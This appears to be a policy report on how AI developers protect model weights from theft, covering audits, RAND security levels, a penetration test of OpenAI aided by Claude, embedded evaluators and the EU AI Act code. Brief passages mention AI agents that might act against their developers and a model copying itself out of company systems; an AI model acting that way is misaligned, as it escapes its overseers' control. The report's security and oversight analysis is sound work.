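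Scores based on public documents reward companies for explaining what they do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) gave Anthropic credit for using two-party control but none for limiting access to weights to relevant staff. Anthropic may have had such a limit, but its policy did not specifically mention one.

In the same study, 16 companies averaged 17% on weight security and 11 of them scored zero, according to EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*. Anthropic scored highest, at 75%. A zero means a company published nothing the scorers could credit, so it doesn't show that the company left its weights unprotected.

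The best-known general grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). In the summer edition, seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June:

- Anthropic: C+
- OpenAI: C
- Google DeepMind: C
- Meta: D+
- xAI: F

These grades are poor guides to espionage risk. None of the index's 37 indicators mentions model theft in its title. The closest cover rewards for reporting system flaws and how companies treat risks in general. xAI's F mostly reflects its safety planning and testing. The company also didn't answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, so the experts had less information about it than about the other four.

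Certificates involve closer inspection, but neither SOC 2 nor ISO 27001 requires a company to withstand a foreign intelligence service. In the stricter kind of SOC 2 report, an independent auditor checks whether the controls a company has described worked over a period of months. An ISO 27001 certificate shows that a company has a systematic way of finding and managing security risks. OpenAI and Anthropic have advertised both, mainly to reassure business customers. The company helps decide which systems the auditor examines, and the auditor could find its login records in perfect order even if its administrators were able to copy the model weights overnight.

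RAND uses more demanding standards. At SL3, a company should follow the US rules for contractors that hold sensitive government information. SL4 includes FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the government's programme for approving ordinary cloud services. Both levels also include many other measures.

Penetration testers try to break into a company's systems to find weaknesses that a review of its written policies would miss. In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, used Claude to break into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They were taking part in a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026). If a small firm could get in, a state intelligence service probably could have too.

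Testers can get into a company's systems without reaching its weights. In Cathedral's test of Anthropic, they reached internal messages but no weights, according to Anthropic. A successful test proves that a weakness exists, but a failed test is harder to interpret because a state service may have two years to attack, while the testers may have had only two weeks.

### The assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

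In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, the kind of access employees have. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication.

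It is unclear whether either arrangement covers theft by spies or staff, though earlier work suggests that theft is not the main subject. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models to find out whether AI agents working inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations of models, which would not include checking who can enter a server room.

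The assessors may still learn something about the risk of theft. An assessor with an employee's access can see how many documents an ordinary employee can open, and one who tests whether an AI agent could copy the weights will also learn about some of the controls that should stop a person from doing so. But an expert on AI behaviour may not recognise a badly protected network, so checking defences against theft would require different people and a wider remit.

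An assessor's right to publish matters as much as its access. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. The newer terms give assessors more independence, but security findings would still be the easiest to redact, because a company can truthfully say that publishing them would help a thief.

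Assessors also become insiders. Researchers at RUSI, a British defence think tank, warned that giving evaluators access to advanced models could lead to leaks or let state-backed hackers in, and found that companies and evaluators had no adequate common standards for this access, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. An intelligence service that can't get into Anthropic might try to hack an assessor's laptop instead. The companies can reduce this risk by limiting and monitoring assessors' access in the same way as employees'.

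### The EU's security rules

Unlike American law, the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure from attack. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to do this.

Companies that sign the code must set a security goal that names the kinds of attacker they intend to stop. The goal must cover insiders, outside attackers without state backing, and any other attackers the company expects. An earlier draft set RAND's SL3 or an equivalent as the minimum. The final version names no RAND level, so companies have more freedom to decide how capable an insider to plan for.

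Its measures include:

- a register of every device and place where the company keeps the weights
- encryption of the weights when the company stores or moves them
- strict limits on which people and software can use the weights, with regular reviews
- background checks on staff and contractors who might get access to them
- training in how to recognise and report insider threats
- barriers that stop a model from copying itself out of the company's systems

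A company can use different measures if they achieve the same aims. The code includes the last item because it also treats AI models as possible insiders. It exempts a model if anyone can already download a more capable one, since a thief would gain little from stealing it.

Anthropic has signed the code, which may conflict with its exclusion of sophisticated insiders. The company could argue that it protects against ordinary insiders and that the code doesn't require it to stop every kind. A regulator could answer that insiders with access to the weights matter most.

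The European Commission enforces the AI Act through its AI Office. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can't fine a company just for breaking the voluntary code, but a company that ignores the code has to show that it meets the Act's requirements some other way. OpenAI and Google have also signed the whole code, and xAI has signed the chapter on safety and security. Meta has not signed, but the Act still applies to it.

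The Commission's powers are most useful for obtaining records and access to models. They are less suited to finding out whether guards at a Texas data centre check badges, or whether an engineer in San Francisco approves requests without reading them. For that, the Commission would probably have to rely on the company's documents or an outside auditor.

### Should governments require more?

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, told the *Financial Times* that developers "should frankly be required to do a lot more". She thought they spent too little on protecting AI, given how dangerous they say it is. RAND thanked her for contributing expertise to its 2024 report, so her view and RAND's scale are not entirely independent.

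The best argument for requiring stronger security is competition. A developer that isolates its systems and restricts its researchers will probably work more slowly than a rival that doesn't. If it is the only one to pay for better security, it loses customers, while much of the benefit goes to the country as a whole. A rule that applies to every American developer removes that disadvantage between American companies, but not against Chinese competitors.

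Rosen said the companies need to cut some systems off from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information, and she accepted that all of this could slow their work (Mehta, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, 2026). RAND expects costs to rise sharply from level to level and says some of the most demanding measures could take years. It advises companies to finish one level before starting the next, unless they need to reach a high level within a few years. Developers worried about Chinese spies do, so they may need to start redesigning data centres for SL4 before they have finished SL3.

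A badly written rule could make companies spend money in the wrong places. RAND warned that an overly prescriptive framework can distract a company from its particular weaknesses, while a very flexible one can leave a company insecure even if it complies. A law that required a result, such as stopping a skilled outside team from reaching the weights, would leave more room for new methods than one that required a fixed list of products. But regulators would then need testers good enough to imitate a state intelligence service.

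Mehta writes that Rosen wants governments to give companies classified assessments of the threats they face and specialist security advice. This would help because an American agency may know before the companies do which software flaw a foreign service is using.

Hersman's *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) proposes a permanent centre where officials and company staff would share classified threat information. Her first priority is preventing people from using AI to make weapons, but the obstacles she describes also apply to espionage. Security clearances take a long time and generally go only to American citizens, so many of the researchers at risk could not read the warnings. She suggests giving them less sensitive summaries. Companies may also hesitate to share what they know if officials could use it to punish them. Anthropic has particular reason to worry after its fight with the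 Commerce Department over Fable, so Hersman wants clear limits on how the government can use the information.

Compulsory checks also raise the question of how much to publish. A report that a named data centre has no limit on copying would be useful to customers and legislators, but even more useful to a thief. A company can also use this danger as an excuse to hide embarrassing failures. One compromise would be to give a regulator the full findings immediately but publish only the company's overall security level, adding details of each weakness after the company has fixed it. The regulator would then hold a list of every major developer's unfixed weaknesses, and would have to protect it about as well as the developers protect their weights.
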